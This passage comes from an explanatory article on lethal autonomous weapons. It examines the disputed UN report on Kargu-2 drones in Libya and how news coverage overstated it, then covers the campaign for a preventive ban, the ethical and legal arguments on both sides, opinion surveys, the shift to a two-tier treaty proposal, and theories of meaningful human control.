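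The first sentence has "or" between the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and the loitering munitions, so it does not specify which kind of aircraft attacked which convoy. The unmanned combat aerial vehicles were larger drones, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, that people fly and aim by remote control. The second sentence describes how the loitering munitions were set up, and most of it would also fit a drone whose operator marks a target and whose software finishes the dive after the link fails. The word "find" is the strongest sign that the Panel meant more than this, because it implies that the drone searches for a target after launch.

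The Panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed or wounded anyone, or that any particular attack took place without an operator. It gave no date or exact place for a Kargu-2 attack, no number of drones and no description of what any of them hit. Paragraph 64 uses the phrase "significant casualties" for Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, but The Verge's otherwise careful article applies it to his forces as a whole.

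The same report contains much firmer evidence about other attacks. The Panel reported that an air strike on Tripoli's military academy on 4 January 2020 killed 30 people, and an annex reproduces a report in which the Libyan defence ministry identified the missile from its fragments. The Kargu-2 passage, by contrast, comes from a summary of how illegal arms deliveries had changed the war, and the Panel's formal finding about the drone was that Turkey had delivered it in breach of the embargo.

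The sourcing is also thin. One footnote covers the whole summary and lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, the Panel's own work and social media commentary. The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own. Aviation Week's *UN* traced the claim to a single confidential source, but the footnote citing that source belongs to the next sentence, about electronic jamming.

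Several news stories date the attack to March 2020, when the offensive began. The Panel's table of embargo violations lists Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May.

The table also lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, without naming a supplier. At least some of the autonomy in the passage may have belonged to this weapon, which homes in on radar signals. "Fire, forget and find" describes Harpy at least as well as Kargu-2, and the Panel credited the autonomous systems with helping to defeat the Pantsirs, which use radar. However, the Panel did not say that Harpy was one of the "other loitering munitions", and Haftar's crews sometimes ran their Pantsirs with cameras instead of radar, which would have left Harpy with no signal to follow.

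### The Turkish replies

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that Kargu-2 used autonomous technology to attack targets. According to EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia, he said that an operator presses a button and can cancel at any time before the attack. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field such a capability "technologically", but that its forces engaged only targets they had identified with complete certainty. He said that a person also controlled the flight to the target.

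Neither STM's advertising nor Güleryüz's account settles whether the Kargu-2 attacked without an operator. STM promoted onboard machine learning for use against "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)", but its promotional videos showed an operator selecting the target before the drone dived. Cancelling an attack, as Güleryüz described, requires a working link, and the Panel had described drones that could attack without one. Turkey could have explained how its forces or their Libyan allies used the weapon, but the Panel listed it among three governments that had failed to answer its questions about arms supplies or had given no detailed information.

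STM has since advertised more autonomy. In July 2025, it announced field tests of a Kargu with a seeker for radio signals (STM, 2025). The drone located the pilot of a hostile FPV drone from the pilot's radio signals, then dived under an operator's control. The seeker works much as Harpy's does, but the signal leads to a person. Civilians also fly drones, so a drone controller's signal is much weaker evidence of a military target than an air-defence radar's signal.

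In May 2026, 20 Kargus under a single operator attacked targets with live anti-personnel warheads at a Turkish military exercise near İzmir. STM said the swarm had detected and classified targets by itself, and Güleryüz called the result "the fully autonomous destruction of targets". The company also says its software can tell people from vehicles and attack whichever suits the warhead on board. But its announcement refers to "designated targets" without explaining who had designated them or how precisely. A demonstration in 2026 is also weak evidence of what the software could do six years earlier.

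### How the claim grew

The story reached the general press at the end of May 2021, more than two months after the date on the Panel's report. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* credits Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling with reporting it first. According to Connecticut Public (2021), Kallenborn wrote that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone.

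Other writers dropped the condition or stated it only later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by saying that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, and adds "if confirmed" in the next sentence. Aviation Week wrote in its headline that the drones attacked "in autonomous mode", but in its first sentence only that one "may have" done so. Military Africa (2021) went furthest, claiming that the UN report described a drone that "hunted down" and killed a human target without being instructed to. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* quoted "autonomous mode" as the report's own wording, but the phrase does not appear in the report's paragraphs about the drones.

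Two publications quote the Panel with an ellipsis that changes its meaning. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, quotes the Panel as writing that fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems". The omitted words include "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", which referred to drones that people fly. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* omits the same words and concludes that autonomous weapons had become "a military reality" by 2021. Both quotations are otherwise accurate, but they present as fact what the Panel gave as one of two alternatives.

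Grey and Segerie (2025) repeat the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey written as a textbook chapter. They cite the Panel for the use of autonomous drones "to track and attack retreating forces in Libya in 2021", and call it one of the first documented cases of such weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control. The fighting took place in 2020; 2021 is the year of the report. The survey does not claim that anyone died, but "documented" is too strong because the Panel documented no individual targeting decision by a drone.

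Some outlets reported the uncertainty. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said that Kargu-2 was "likely used", and both Al-Monitor and Connecticut Public pointed out that the Panel had not specified whether anyone was killed. Experts read the passage differently. Kallenborn told The Verge that the passage "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. McDonald accepted that Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but doubted that anyone knew whether it had. McDonald's reading is closer to the text. The report is reasonable evidence that Turkey supplied Kargu-2s and that Haftar's opponents used them, but it does not establish that one of them chose a person and attacked.

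### Telling the two modes apart

Better reporting would have prevented the exaggeration, but it could not have established whether the Kargu-2 was used autonomously. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", Kallenborn told The Verge. The airframe, camera and warhead are the same, and only the software setting differs. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he says the remaining question is whether an operator decided to use the autonomous mode against people, which would be difficult to check.

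The Panel was badly placed to check this. According to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French article on the case, the war and the pandemic forced the investigators to gather most of their evidence from a distance, largely from testimony and social media. The article expresses doubt that anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic.

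Even a recording of the radio spectrum might not show whether an operator chose the target. If investigators found no signal to or from the drone during its last ten seconds, the operator might have marked a truck just before the link failed, or might never have seen the truck. A working link would be ambiguous too, because a drone can send back video while its software chooses the target.

Wreckage also may not show whether a drone attacked without an operator. Fragments can identify it as a Kargu-2 and perhaps show what warhead it carried. A memory chip might record the mode, if it survived the explosion and someone could read it. Otherwise the best evidence would be the mission settings and logs on the operator's ground unit, which stay with the force that launched the attack. In Libya even the cause of a particular death could be uncertain, because the same offensive involved howitzers,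 rocket launchers and larger drones.

This problem hardly arises with Harpy. It has no mode in which an operator watches a video feed and picks the target, so if investigators can show that a Harpy struck a radar, they also know that the weapon made the final selection. Identifying the weapon becomes less useful as manufacturers put manual and autonomous modes in the same drone. Claims about a Ukrainian test in 2024 and a strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 raise the same difficulty.

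Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thinks the search for a first autonomous killing is a distraction. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argues that a commander can use such a drone lawfully without live supervision, for example by confining it to an area with no civilians. He also asks critics to explain why a drone that selects individual fighters is less humane than artillery that hits many people at once.

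Nasu sees more difficulty in the case the Panel described, where drones pursued a retreating force, because some of its fighters may be wounded or trying to surrender. Software might recognise that a fighter has dropped a rifle, but an injured fighter may be unable to drop it. Like the ICRC, Nasu invokes the ban on leaving no survivors. A commander might break this ban by using a drone that they know cannot spare such people.

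To apply that test, an investigator would have to know which mode the crew had used. If an operator aimed the drone, the investigator would ask what the operator could see on the screen. If the software chose the target, the investigator would ask about the search area, the software's known errors and what the commander had been told about them.

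## The campaign for a preventive ban

In 2009, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The United States was already killing people with remotely piloted drones in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the four academics wanted governments to agree on limits before software began choosing the targets. They had never got a treaty adopted, but Human Rights Watch, which took up the cause in 2012, had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

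### From *Losing Humanity* to a coalition of 300 groups

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. They asked governments to prohibit the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", by treaty and in national law. The term covered weapons with a human out of the loop and weapons whose human supervisor had too little control to matter. They treated ship-defence guns such as Phalanx as precursors and cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away. Eighteen months later, Human Rights Watch (2014) still wrote that such weapons, which it defined as able to select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement", did not exist. Harpy arguably fitted that definition.

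The coalition now called Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the coalition called at its launch for a preemptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

The same month, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, the South African law professor Christof Heyns, finished a study for the Human Rights Council. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked for less than the coalition did. He wanted each state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using the weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework, and a panel of experts to propose one within a year. He urged speed because, as with other technologies, nobody knows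 enough about a weapon's risks to write good rules before it exists, and once it does, the people who have invested in it resist them. He also pointed out that governments had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance. When he presented the study on 30 May 2013, twenty governments responded in the first UN debate on such weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*.

AI researchers joined the campaign in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released their open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. By then, more than a thousand people working in AI and robotics had signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria.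 They expected such weapons within years. Their proposed ban was narrower than the coalition's because it covered only "offensive" weapons and would still allow missile defences.

The institute's short film *Slaughterbots* reached a much larger audience. It appeared in November 2017, as the UN expert group on autonomous weapons held its first meeting. In the story, palm-sized drones with face recognition and a few grams of explosive kill politicians and students whom an unknown attacker has chosen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says at the end of the film that the necessary technologies already exist.

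Human Rights Watch stopped coordinating the coalition in 2021. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, the coalition is now an association registered in Geneva with more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries. Its steering committee includes Amnesty International, the Dutch peace group PAX and the committee that academics formed in 2009. The coalition's goals now also cover policing and border control, so they would apply to a police drone like ShadowHawk if software chose the target.

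### The blinding-laser precedent

Governments banned landmines and cluster munitions after those weapons had injured civilians for decades. For campaigners who wanted to ban autonomous weapons before they caused similar harm, the best model was Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in October 1995, which prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch (2019), which had campaigned for the protocol, cited it as a precedent for a preemptive ban when speaking for the coalition at the UN talks that March. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that governments adopted the protocol by consensus, as the convention requires.

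Blinding lasers had already been built when they were banned. The US Army had a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and a Chinese company was showing a portable model at arms fairs. The ban was preventive in the sense that no army had yet issued such weapons widely. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore be comparable even if prototypes existed, but Harpy was already in service, which undermines the comparison.

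Armies would also lose more by giving up autonomous weapons than by giving up blinding lasers. A soldier who can blind an enemy with a laser can usually shoot him instead, and the protocol left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling optical equipment. Autonomy is harder to replace. A drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams signals, and one operator can launch many of them. Preventive bans have a poor record against weapons that turn out to be useful. In 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several major powers refused to join when it came up for renewal in 1907, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman troops in Libya.

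A blinding laser is also a particular device that causes a particular injury. The law has long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and lifelong blindness was a vivid example. An autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one, so the objection is to how it selects its target. Autonomy is also a function that engineers can add to many existing weapons, often through software. Heyns warned in 2013 that such weapons would be difficult to restrict because they combine several technologies, many of which have other uses. He cited experts who thought rules should address intent or use instead of hardware.

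The protocol is more useful as a model for a narrower treaty. Lasers also have many uses, and the protocol banned only those designed to blind people. It exempted blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate use and required armies to take precautions with the lasers they kept. A treaty could likewise ban drones designed to select people as targets and restrict how armies use the rest. The protocol bans use and transfer but not development or production, so the coalition's original demand went further than its own precedent.

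### Whether machines can follow the rules of war

*Losing Humanity* begins its case for a ban with the rules of distinction and proportionality. Applying these rules requires judging intentions and circumstances, especially where fighters wear no uniform. Software cannot do this reliably, so armies could not lawfully use it to select targets. The report concludes that governments should ban autonomous weapons before armies buy them.

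The last step needs further argument. Heyns observed that using a weapon that cannot reliably distinguish civilians is already unlawful, so campaigners must also argue that armies will not enforce this rule on themselves once they own the weapons. The claim about software also depends on the setting. Heyns thought a machine that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might comply, but one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

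Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disputes the assumption that humans are better than machines at sparing civilians. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge. Arkin cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so its designers could let it move closer to a person whose status is unclear and fire only after being fired on. Some lawyers argue that if machines did prove better at sparing civilians, armies might have a duty to use them.

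Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", a separate program that checks each attack suggested by the robot's planning software against a list of rules before releasing the weapon. It blocks the attack if any rule forbids it or if no rule or order requires it. Otherwise, it estimates the damage to civilians, compares this with the importance of the target, and searches for a weapon or angle that does less harm.

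The governor can apply its rules only to the facts that the robot's sensors and recognition software supply. If the software labels a surrendering man as an armed enemy, the governor will apply the rule for armed enemies to him, even if it works as designed. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU in November 2026 that current technology still did not understand contextual signals as a person would. Arkin's comparison also suits a robot that replaces an infantryman better than one that replaces a remotely piloted drone, because the drone's pilot is in no danger and so has less reason to shoot out of fear.

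Arkin supported a moratorium until machines could meet the standard, so he and the campaigners disagreed less about the weapons of 2013 than about whether to ban later ones.

### Who would be responsible

Sparrow, one of the four founders of the 2009 committee, made the best-known argument about responsibility in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He then imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may not be to blame, because if they warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, the army accepted the risk. And if the machine truly makes its own choices, they can no more control those choices than parents can control a grown child. The commander's order did not determine whom the machine would kill. Blaming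 the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that nobody is fairly responsible and that armies should not use such weapons. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

Under the military doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were going to commit crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Heyns considered extending this doctrine to autonomous robots but doubted that commanders would understand the software well enough to be fairly blamed. The doctrine also applies only if the subordinate commits a crime, which a machine cannot do.

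A simpler reply treats the drone as a weapon that its commander fires. On the Red Cross's reading, the attack begins when the commander activates the drone, so the commander is the attacker and is directly responsible for that decision. If a drone is known to sometimes misread surrender, an officer who sends it after a retreating unit has made a reckless decision, and judging it so doesn't require a theory of robot responsibility. Sparrow was writing about machines whose reasons for acting nobody could predict. Most current weapons match sensor data to a target profile that people have chosen, and their users can know a good deal about how often they fail.

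A smaller gap in criminal responsibility remains, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. A commander who tested the drone properly and chose a sensible area has probably committed no crime if it kills a family by accident. The same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions, and in both cases the state may still owe reparations. Autonomous weapons could make such accidents more common and make it easier for a commander to pass off recklessness as a software fault. Heyns said armies could name the responsible person before each use, fit the weapons with recorders, and review the recording after every death. Such recordings would also have helped the UN investigators in Libya, who had no logs from the Kargu-2 drones.

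### Dignity and public conscience

Heyns called the objection based on human dignity an "overriding consideration", because improving the machines would not resolve it. According to this objection, killing a person, even an enemy soldier in war, is so grave that somebody must consciously decide to do it and bear the moral burden. On this view, a machine cannot understand what it takes from the people it kills, so it wrongs them even when the law allows an army to kill them. Heyns added that soldiers sometimes show mercy that the law does not require, and that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never do so.

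In November 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk likewise said that a machine "must never have the power to decide" whether someone survives, and called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

Critics reply that victims of war have never received this kind of consideration. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away knows nothing about the people in it, and most people do not consider shelling a special affront to dignity. A commander who launches an autonomous drone has also decided to kill, though the decision concerns a category of people rather than a particular person. Critics also argue that if autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, banning them to protect dignity would cost lives, a trade those civilians would be unlikely to accept.

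Defenders of the argument can accept that drawback, as people do when they reject torture even where it might save lives. They can also partly answer the comparison with artillery, because a drone, unlike a shell, can single out one person by face or clothing. But the argument applies only to attacks on people, not to a weapon that destroys an uncrewed radar, so it supports a ban on targeting people much better than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

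Campaigners cite the Martens clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the 1899 Hague peace conference, as a legal basis for a ban. Under the clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience and so already conflict with the law. Other lawyers read the clause more narrowly, as a reminder that an army's conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty prohibits it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective response to fast-changing military technology, but did not conclude that it outlawed nuclear weapons. The clause alone is therefore unlikely to ban autonomous weapons, though it gives public opinion some legal weight in treaty negotiations.

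### Cheap weapons and easier wars

The researchers who signed the 2015 letter cared most about proliferation. Unlike nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large factories, autonomous drones can be built with commercial parts and software that anyone can copy. If one major power built such weapons in quantity, they argued, others would follow, prices would fall, and the weapons would reach the black market as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". A buyer would no longer need loyal soldiers to carry out a massacre. WGCU reports that human rights groups fear a swarm could be programmed to kill everyone in a red sweater or everyone speaking a certain language.

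Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy, answered *Slaughterbots* in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He doubted that governments would mass-produce a weapon so suited to murdering civilians, and that they would let terrorists obtain it in large numbers. He also thought defences would appear, some as simple as wire netting, and argued that a treaty would not stop an amateur from putting recognition software on a hobby drone. Russell and three colleagues from the institute replied that arms makers already sold small lethal drones, and that nobody can put netting around a whole city.

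A ban seems better suited to preventing arms factories from mass-producing these weapons than to preventing attacks with a handful of home-made ones. The ban on chemical weapons works similarly. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made its own nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but a group cannot simply order large quantities from an arms company. Autonomous drones are a harder case because their parts have far more civilian uses than nerve gas does.

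Campaigners also worry that governments will start wars more readily if machines do the fighting, because voters and politicians often oppose a war for fear of losing their own soldiers. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, object that the same could be said of body armour or any other technology that saves soldiers' lives, and few people want soldiers to die as a check on their governments. Heyns answered that protecting soldiers is different from removing them, since a side that risks nothing is no longer really fighting a war. He added that total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. For example, if such weapons halved the deaths in an average war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half. Nobody has good evidence on how the weapons would affect the frequency of war, and remotely piloted drones, which already keep their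 operators safe, may have caused much of the change that campaigners fear.

### Anderson and Waxman's case for regulation

Anderson and Waxman set out the fullest early case against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) and a longer paper the following year. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. An army would first automate a drone's flight, then its evasive manoeuvres, then its response to an incoming missile, because a human would be too slow to choose one. Each step would look like a modest improvement, so a government would never notice that it had built a "killer robot" and needed to stop. A treaty would have to draw a line somewhere along this path, and governments would disagree about which side their weapons were on.

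Some opponents of a ban also expected it to be nearly impossible to enforce, since an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether a person or software selects its targets. They thought law-abiding armies would give up the weapons while others kept them. If Arkin was right that such machines might spare civilians, a ban would stop their development. They saw individual criminal responsibility as only one way to make armies obey the law, and did not think it important enough to justify giving up that possible protection for civilians.

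They proposed that the United States and its allies regulate the weapons under existing law by strictly reviewing each new one, publishing their standards, and sharing good practice until other countries adopted it. Heyns likewise praised the Pentagon's 2012 directive as a useful act of self-restraint, although he put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy the weapons.

Their forecast of gradual automation has held up well. Ukrainian manufacturers first sold software that guides a drone through the last seconds of its dive, and only later software that searches for targets. Their remedy has worked less well, because national reviews are mostly secret and shared standards spread slowly among armies that are fighting each other. Gradual automation is a reason to set some limits early, since governments that wait for a clear threshold may pass it without noticing.

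### What surveys have found

The campaign has used opinion polls as evidence of public conscience. It commissioned the market-research company Ipsos to survey nearly 19,000 adults online in 26 countries in late 2018. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike present-day drones, select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Sixty-one per cent opposed it, 22 per cent supported it and the rest were unsure. Opposition was 59 per cent in Russia and 52 per cent in the United States. Two-thirds of the opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

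The wording may have raised these figures somewhat, because it mentioned morality before asking for an opinion and left out reasons for using the weapons, such as protecting soldiers or keeping up with an enemy. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, had found in experiments published in 2016 that Americans became more favourable to autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect US troops or that other countries were building them.

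*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a newer survey with less clear results. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). One was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

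This was the least popular of the six in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. The same people also rated their agreement with a statement that machines should not be allowed to decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, and those in the countries below agreed very strongly.

| Country | Autonomous defence system is appropriate (average, 1–7) | Machines should never decide on life and death (average, 1–7) |
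|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 |

The averages conflict unless many respondents saw the weapon as an exception to the principle. They may have done so because the question described a defensive system and "enemy units", which suggests vehicles as much as people. Jungherr and colleagues think respondents would have opposed an offensive weapon more strongly. People also tend to agree with a firmly worded moral statement when doing so has no consequences for them. Many were unsure, and almost a quarter of the British sample gave no rating for the weapon, compared with 7 per cent who skipped the statement of principle.

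Belief in the general benefits of AI predicted people's ratings of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as principled opposition did. Principled opposition had almost no connection with people's average rating across all six uses. This suggests that campaigners can rely on public unease about machines that kill on their own, but not on a wider rejection of military AI. The two surveys cannot show whether opposition has fallen since 2018, because they asked different questions in different countries. The newer survey also omitted Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Turkey, where people have more direct experience of war or of these weapons.

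### From a ban to prohibitions and regulation

The coalition changed its request in 2019. In March it still asked the UN expert group for a ban treaty and rejected codes of conduct, political declarations and compendiums of good military practice. By August, Human Rights Watch (2019) was telling governments on the coalition's behalf that enshrining human control in law "requires both prohibitions and positive obligations". The coalition had by then nearly doubled in a year, to 113 organisations in 57 countries.

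The campaign published the details of its proposed treaty that November. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which helped to write the proposal, describes three elements. Governments would accept a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would prohibit weapons that select and engage targets and are by their nature morally or legally unacceptable. For all other weapons that select targets from sensor data, they would accept positive obligations to ensure people remained in control. A treaty like this would prohibit a drone that targets people by their body heat, for example. An army could keep a ship's gun that shoots down missiles if it limited where and for how long the gun could fire by itself.

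The clinic explains that the proposal had to cover all weapons that select targets from sensor data, so that it would not miss any of the troubling ones. Banning them all would have outlawed missile defences that the coalition did not want to remove. Human control also depends on how an army uses a weapon. A loitering munition might be acceptable for ten minutes over open sea but not for nine hours over a town, and a ban on the munition would prohibit both uses. Politics probably mattered too, because governments that own such missile defences would not have signed a treaty banning them.

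The change was partly one of form, since Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) states that the prohibitions and obligations together would "effectively" ban fully autonomous weapons, the original goal. But unlike the slogan of a total ban, the new approach openly allows some weapons that select their own targets to stay in service. The coalition has since endorsed what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch said in May 2025 that the first tier should cover weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people.

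The second of those prohibitions is now the coalition's main disagreement with the text under discussion at the UN. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) welcomes the text as a basis for negotiation but objects that governments have not addressed anti-personnel weapons. The coalition counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but not all of them necessarily want to ban the ones that target people.

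In August 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called autonomous weapons "already a reality", and the coalition wrote that armies were deploying them in Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might still come before such weapons are common. Activists told the Associated Press that drones that can strike independently had been used in a few places but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The same article reports that the November review conference agreed only to two more years of talks, which the coalition called a "watered-down mandate".

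In its August paper, the coalition had already urged willing governments to go ahead without the others if necessary. This would follow the model of the 1997 landmine treaty, which governments negotiated outside the UN after the weapon had spread. The United States never joined that treaty, but over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile, as WGCU notes. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack, and governments that feel similarly threatened might also leave a treaty on autonomous weapons.

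## Meaningful human control: the proposal and its tests

The general obligation in the coalition's proposed treaty is to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This proposal began as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft was less firm. It described an aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the evidence of its own sensors. The note said this would be legal as long as the software had properly assessed the rules of war.

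*Killer Robots*, published by Article 36 in April 2013, compared the two positions. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, helped found Stop Killer Robots. It objected that a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. It asked the government to promise *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*. The people planning an attack would need to know about the target area, why the system had suggested a particular object, and what the weapon would do there. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weighed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result.

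In November 2013, Article 36 wrote a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, with examples of failed and partial control. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop but has no meaningful control. A commander who uses a sensor-fused artillery shell, such as the German SMArt 155, may have some. The shell searches a set area and strikes the first object whose heat matches a fighting vehicle's engine. The commander does not choose the vehicle but does set the search area shortly before firing, and the shell soon neutralises itself if it finds nothing. Article 36 counted these limits on space and time as a form of control, but warned that a tractor or a school bus might match the same profile.

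In April 2016 the group's managing partner, Richard Moyes, gave the UN talks a fuller list of what control requires (Article 36, 2016). The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon, and the place where it will operate. A person must judge and act while that information is still current, and may need to be able to stop a weapon that operates for a long time. Accountability must extend beyond the commander to the people who make and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

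An officer who sends a loitering munition after tanks lacks accurate information if nobody has told them that the recognition software also reacts to bulldozers. The officer's judgement is not timely if the last pictures of the area date from the previous evening and refugees have since arrived.

Moyes treated control as a matter of degree. When the surroundings are equally complex, a larger search area or a longer flight makes the result less predictable and so reduces control. But a wide stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

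### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 described what control consists of but gave no theory of why it makes people responsible. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose severe agoraphobia stops them from going into the street to help an injured neighbour fails the first test, because they see the reason to go but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person may pass the first test but fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its crew and the screens between them as one way of deciding,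 and ask whether it passes both tests.

Their **tracking** condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a commander wants to strike a building only if no children are inside. The system meets the condition if it would detect any children inside, would not report children when there were none, and would change the attack accordingly.

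A good record is not enough, because software can give right answers for the wrong reasons. In one well-known demonstration, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background of the photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A tank recogniser with a similar flaw could pass every test on a training range and fail in a town.

Their **tracing** condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can go back to an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink, even though they were in no state to drive well when it happened.

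A responsibility gap can open even when everyone means well. The programmers may know exactly where the software fails but assume that commanders will allow for it. The commanders may accept responsibility but overrate the software because they haven't been properly trained. Nobody then has both the understanding and the acceptance of responsibility that tracing requires. Better training for commanders could close this gap, so it is easier to fix than the one in Sparrow's argument about responsibility.

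Under the two conditions, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and uses it for that reason, has it under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this odd-sounding consequence. They regard control as necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient, so the law of armed conflict still has to forbid the attack.

They thought that the robots of 2018 could not meet the tracking condition if left to start attacks by themselves in unstructured environments, but they left open whether later robots could. The theory does not fix how responsive a system must be, and they concede that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. An army would therefore need a more concrete standard to check whether its own drone passed.

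### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its user

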